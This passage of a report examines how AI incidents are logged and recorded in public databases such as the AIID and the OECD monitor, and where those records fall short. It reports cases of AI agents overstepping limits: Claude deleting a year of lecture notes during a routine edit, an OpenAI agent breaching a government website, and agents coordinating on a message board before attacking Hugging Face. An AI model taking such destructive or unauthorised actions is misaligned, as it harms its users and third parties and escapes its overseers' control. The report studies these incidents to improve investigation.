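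Storing the log costs much less than designing it, securing it and answering requests for data. An employer that receives 100,000 applications a year and keeps 200 kilobytes for each would need 20 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. A short list of required fields would reduce the legal work because companies would no longer have to guess what to log. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that companies also need forensic examinations of models for mergers, restructuring and supplier checks. Some of the records would therefore be worth keeping even without an incident.

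Privacy is a stronger objection to longer retention. Most rejected applicants will never complain, and many would prefer the employer not to hold their CVs for years. But an employer could keep a small record for two years of the application number, software version, score, main reasons and the name of any recruiter who reviewed the application. It could delete the CV after six months unless the applicant complained or asked to have it kept. The score and reasons would still be personal data, but they would reveal much less than the full application.

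Companies also worry that logs and system prompts reveal trade secrets. Under NHTSA's crash reporting order, they can ask the regulator to keep details such as the software version confidential, and California exempts incident reports from its public records law. This protects the company while informing the regulator, but it may leave an injured person with nothing to use in court. In a lawsuit, a judge can let the other side's expert examine the logs under a protective order, as in the ChatGPT copyright case. Since access to logs can be restricted in these ways, protecting trade secrets is a poor reason not to keep them.

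## What AI incident databases record and how they check it

Regulators and judges can sometimes read a company's logs in confidence, but almost everyone else learns about AI incidents from public databases, which get most of their information from the news.

The non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database (AIID). The database's first contributors built it from Google searches, reading promising links from the top three pages of results. Anyone can now submit a source, and human editors decide what to do with it. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has a monitor that collects news reports automatically.

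AIAAIC, which Charlie Pownall founded in 2019 according to beSpacific, covers controversies as well as harms. Its submission form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, requires links to trusted sources but not the name of the AI system. The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify the AIID's reports by type of risk and severity. It doesn't collect incidents itself, so it has the same gaps as the AIID.

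| | Who adds incidents | Who checks them | What it keeps of the source | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Anyone can submit a source | Human editors | The text, with the download date | Over 750 incidents in 2024 |
| OECD monitor | Software that scans the news | Language models | Links to articles | About 18,900 incidents and hazards in November 2026 |
| AIAAIC | Anyone can submit a case | Reviewers | Links | Over 1,000 entries in an older count |
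| MIT tracker | Takes reports from the AIID | A language model classifies them | Relies on the AIID | Depends on the AIID |

The AIID figure comes from *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), which also counted more than 3,000 reports. The OECD figure comes from the home page of its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. The two totals aren't comparable because the OECD also counts hazards, meaning events that could plausibly lead to harm. Six of the first 16 entries on its list in mid-November 2026 were hazards, including Norway's restrictions on new data centres and a forecast of job losses in Germany. The OECD also classified a survey about rehired workers as an incident. The AIID normally excludes forecasts and surveys that don't identify a specific event.

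### From a court filing to an AIID entry

The AI Incident Database records public allegations of harm or near harm and doesn't decide whether they are true. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. If the AI made a difference, the editor searches for an existing entry on the same event before creating a new one.

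One example in the guide is an emergency motion containing AI-generated legal errors, which the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed in a bankruptcy case. Editors date such an entry by the court filing, not by the first news story. They can name the law firm as the deployer and the parties to the case as those harmed, but they must not guess who made the AI tool, for example from the AI companies among the firm's clients.

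The entry has fields for the developer, deployer, harmed parties and systems involved, plus a description of about 500 characters, but none for the prompt, the system prompt or the logs. A researcher could check the errors in the faulty motion, which is in the court's files, but couldn't tell from the entry whether a lawyer had asked the AI for real cases or for a rough draft with placeholders.

Editors prefer primary documents, such as court filings and regulators' notices, if ordinary readers can get and understand them. They accept a social media post if it is the only direct evidence and someone can preserve or corroborate it. They save the full text of each source in case the web page disappears. But they remove menus and advertisements first, and the submission form has no field for a hash of the original page. Anyone who suspects that an editor accidentally dropped a sentence has to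 find another copy of the page.

If later reporting undermines the claim that AI was involved, AIID editors should revise the entry or even remove it from the incident collection. They should add a note when they change which events an entry covers. Merging two company records is riskier, because editors can't undo it through the ordinary interface. A merge can also raise a company's incident count without any new incident, so Atherton and McGregor advise researchers to record the date they accessed the data.

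### How the OECD monitor reads the news

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a daily process with almost no human involvement. A news service called Event Registry groups articles about the same event and passes on the groups that mention AI, about 1,000 a day. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, discards events that seem irrelevant, and the larger GPT-4o sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.

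The models then classify the individual articles, and the monitor uses the most common label. If the event summary suggests an incident but two of three articles describe only a hazard, the monitor records a hazard. Another model uses three articles from prominent outlets to write the title, summary and labels. Finally, it compares the summary with the ten most similar ones already in the monitor and decides whether to merge them.

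This lets the OECD cover far more news than human editors could, but errors are hard to fix. The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become separate events. The model writes the summary when the event first enters the monitor. If a newspaper corrects its story a week later, the correction may appear as a second event while the first summary stays wrong. The OECD doesn't independently verify the articles.

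The monitor's rate of growth is unclear. The methodology gives an average of about 10 new incidents and hazards a day in one place and 30 in another. The monitor's total rose from about 14,933 in mid-May 2026, when the latest entries in the OECD listing were from 18 May, to about 18,935 on 10 November. This is an increase of roughly 23 a day, but the OECD is also reclassifying older entries, which could change the total.

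### Claude and the missing lecture notes

An entry dated 9 November 2026 shows how little evidence survives this process. William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Anthropic's Claude to do a routine edit, and Claude deleted a year of lecture notes and the syllabus. The files were later recovered. The table shows what the OECD listing contains.

| Evidence | What the listing contains |
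|---|---|
| Exact prompt | Only that it was an editing task |
| System prompt | Nothing |
| Model version | Only the name "Claude" |
| Output | The result, but not Claude's messages or the commands it ran |
| Time | A date, with no hour |
| Original log | Nothing |

Even the entry's date may not be the day Claude deleted the files. Another entry, dated 10 November, describes an OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian government website in June. A third, dated 9 November, covers exam cheating in South Korea that its own summary places in 2023. In these cases at least, the monitor's dates seem to reflect when the news was reported rather than when the incident happened.

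A researcher could use the entry as a lead, since it identifies the professor, the product and the kind of harm, and the linked articles may contain more. The researcher could also reasonably count it as a report of an AI assistant deleting files. But the entry describes the deletion as a malfunction without enough evidence to show what went wrong. It also labels Claude as having a human in the loop but doesn't record whether Baude approved the deletion.

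### What would explain the deletion

Ezell and colleagues propose sorting the causes of an agent's failure into three groups. System factors come from how companies build the agent, including its training, system prompt and surrounding software. Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the information available at the time. Cognitive errors are failures to notice something, understand it, choose a suitable action or carry it out. Ezell and colleagues stress that this category describes behaviour and doesn't assume a human-like mind.

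Applied to Baude's files, the framework suggests several explanations that an investigator could test.

| Possible cause | Type of factor | Evidence that would help test it |
|---|---|---|
| The software let Claude delete files without asking | System | Software version and permission settings |
| The request was ambiguous | Contextual | The exact prompt and earlier messages |
| Claude took the notes for an unwanted duplicate | Cognitive error in understanding | The files it read and its written reasoning |
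| Claude meant to edit a file but ran the wrong command | Cognitive error in execution | The tool call and its result |

More than one cause could apply. An ambiguous request might have led to the mistake, and a confirmation step might have prevented the damage. Allowing for several causes is a strength of the framework because each one calls for a different repair. But the boundaries between the groups can be unclear, and Ezell and colleagues haven't tested whether two investigators would classify the same incident the same way.

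They want incident reports to include the exact model and system version, non-sensitive settings, the tools the agent used and redacted logs. Developers should keep fuller logs for investigators and a record of what changed in each new version. For serious incidents, they should also let investigators work with the same version in the same software environment, either at the company's offices or through a special interface that exposes some of the model's internals. For example, an investigator could then try Baude's request with and without a confirmation step.

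The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group whose founders include Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, similarly advises security teams in its 2025 AI Incident Response Framework to capture prompts, model activity, tool calls and changes to an agent's memory. A company that followed this advice would have most of the evidence in the table. But the framework is voluntary and meant to help companies respond to their own incidents, so it doesn't give a public database access to that evidence.

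### An optional date and an optional version

The OECD has also designed a form for reports from people with direct knowledge of an incident. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) selects 29 of 88 possible criteria from four existing systems. Ten of the 29 appeared in at least three of the systems, and the other 19 filled gaps.

Only seven fields are mandatory: the title, description, AI system's role, submitter's details, supporting material, severity and type of harm. The date, the name and version of the system, the organisations involved and the steps to reproduce the incident are all optional. A submitter could therefore complete a report about a chatbot giving someone dangerous advice without identifying the chatbot or giving the date.

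Making so many fields optional is sensible because an injured person often doesn't know the model version, and a form that required it would exclude them. But a company reporting its own system does know the version. The framework already has a field for the submitter's relationship to the incident, so it could require the version and date from developers and deployers while leaving them optional for everyone else. Perset and colleagues allow national authorities to make more fields mandatory.

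The form also lets people upload files. A user could attach an exported conversation, and the database could hash it on arrival. This would preserve more evidence than a link to a news story does. The OECD is still developing the submission process for its monitor.

### Errors that don't cancel out

*From Incidents to Insights* (2025) warns that the AIID is not a representative sample of AI harms, mainly because it depends on media reports, almost all in English. The number of reports attached to an incident also doesn't measure public attention, because one prolific person often submits most of them. One such submitter said they stopped looking for articles when new ones added nothing interesting, or when they ran out of time.

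*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six stages an incident must pass through to reach a public database. Someone must detect the harm, recognise AI as a cause and create a record that survives. The record must reach someone who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the incident must fit the database's definition.

Differences at each stage can compound into a large bias. Suppose fatal robotaxi crashes have a 90% chance of passing each stage, and wrongly refused benefit claims have a 50% chance. About 53% of the crashes would reach the database, but only 1.6% of the refusals would. If the two were equally common, the database would contain 34 times as many crashes as refusals.

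Classification adds further errors. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found entries that might not count as AI incidents under some definitions and recommended regular audits of the databases. It also counted 23 AIID incidents with an unknown deployer. In AIAAIC, 424 incidents, or 46.9%, were in the United States. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) points out that data from AIID and AIAAIC is hard to combine because the two databases differ so much in structure and detail.

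*Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* also shows how a ranking can depend on the field a researcher counts. In its AIID data, Tesla was the most frequent deployer, with 39 incidents, and OpenAI had 20. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 incidents with the risks that companies disclose to investors. It links OpenAI to more incidents than any other company in its sample except Alphabet, but it counts providers as well as deployers. If a criminal uses ChatGPT in a scam, the criminal is the deployer and OpenAI is the provider, so OpenAI appears only in the second count. OpenAI's position may also have worsened, but these two rankings can't show that.

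*Whose Risks Count?* used language models to label incidents and company filings, and acknowledges that the models may have misread some. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) combined 1,331 incidents involving children from AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD monitor. It recorded only one main failure per incident, and not who provided or deployed the system. It also found no account from a child, because every incident came through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform. Slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, are probably undercounted because they rarely produce a single event to report.

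### Whether pattern-finding needs better records

Databases exist mainly to reveal patterns, and many patterns are visible without evidence that would stand up in court. A council can tell from 50 short accident reports that a junction is dangerous, without inspecting every car. Fifty reports of AI assistants deleting files would be a good reason to add a confirmation step, even if nobody had the prompts. Requiring full logs would exclude most victims and delay warnings. It would also be impractical for deliberate misuse, which McGregor describes as "approaching an infinity" in slides for a NIST workshop.

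An OECD paper groups the monitor's reports into 14 themes and tracks how each theme's share of coverage changes. News reports are the right evidence for studying coverage, but they are much weaker evidence of how often harms happen.

Averaging many records helps only if their errors are random. For example, a chatbot might cause 60 incidents in the six months before a safety update in June and 20 in the six months after it. If journalists reported 20 of the earlier incidents only after the update, a database that used the dates of the news stories would show 40 incidents in each period. This would hide the improvement, and adding more records with the same delays wouldn't reveal it. The AIID prefers the date of the event, which avoids this problem when editors can find that date.

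Missing version information causes a similar problem. Atherton and McGregor warn that a product may be a very different system in 2026 than it was in 2022, even if its name is the same. A researcher who treats the two as one system could blame the current model for failures that its developer has already fixed, or miss a new fault because the old model was better.

Patterns of causes are the most vulnerable. Ezell and colleagues discuss two crashes involving the same self-driving vehicle, one after unexpected braking and the other after it misidentified a stop sign. A database might classify both as injury collisions caused by conditions that differed from the training data. To prevent a third crash, engineers would need to know which fault to fix.

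A database should show how reliable each important field is, even though it doesn't need to prove every incident to a court's standard. For example, it could mark whether a model version came from the company's log, the user's screenshot or a journalist's guess. It could also list who holds the original log and publish the log's hash, without publishing the conversation. Researchers could then check whether a pattern remains when they analyze only the more reliable records.

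### Confidential reports

Public databases are of little use to an employee who has seen a failure that never reached the news. AIAAIC promises to handle reports in strict confidence, but asks for the submitter's real name and links to supporting sources. Ezell and colleagues say that there is no dedicated, secure system for sharing detailed incident data, and that uncertainty about legal liability discourages companies from reporting.

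Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and others in aviation have been able to send confidential reports to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines. Its analysts can call the reporter with questions before removing their name and other identifying details. A pilot who files within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation. Accidents and crimes aren't protected, and reports of them go to the authorities with the names attached.

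A similar system might have helped before the attack on Hugging Face. Someone at OpenAI could have confidentially reported the agents' message board when staff discovered it on 27 June, and other companies could have checked their own servers. A ten-day deadline would have ended on 7 July, two days before the agents began the attack. OpenAI might not have acted differently, but people outside the company would have known about the message board.

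Confidential reports are poor evidence of what happened in a particular case. NASA removes the author's identity from each report, so a court can't question the author. The reports also can't show how common a problem is, because some people report far more readily than others. They work best for near misses, where the aim is to warn people quickly and nobody needs to prove who was responsible.

AI incident databases need to operate alongside mandatory reporting of serious harm. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, divides reports into mandatory ones, voluntary ones, and those from the public and journalists. Carnegie Mellon University (2026) proposes a mandatory US repository, under federal oversight, of validated reports from people with first-hand knowledge. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) finds broad support for incident reporting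 but disagreement about its purpose and design.

Separating the report from the evidence could reduce the conflict. An engineer could send a confidential description of a near miss, while the company kept the original logs under its own duty to preserve them. If investigators later found that the incident had caused serious harm, they could request those logs without using the engineer's report as proof. This would protect the engineer only if investigators could identify the right logs from other information and the company hadn't already deleted them.
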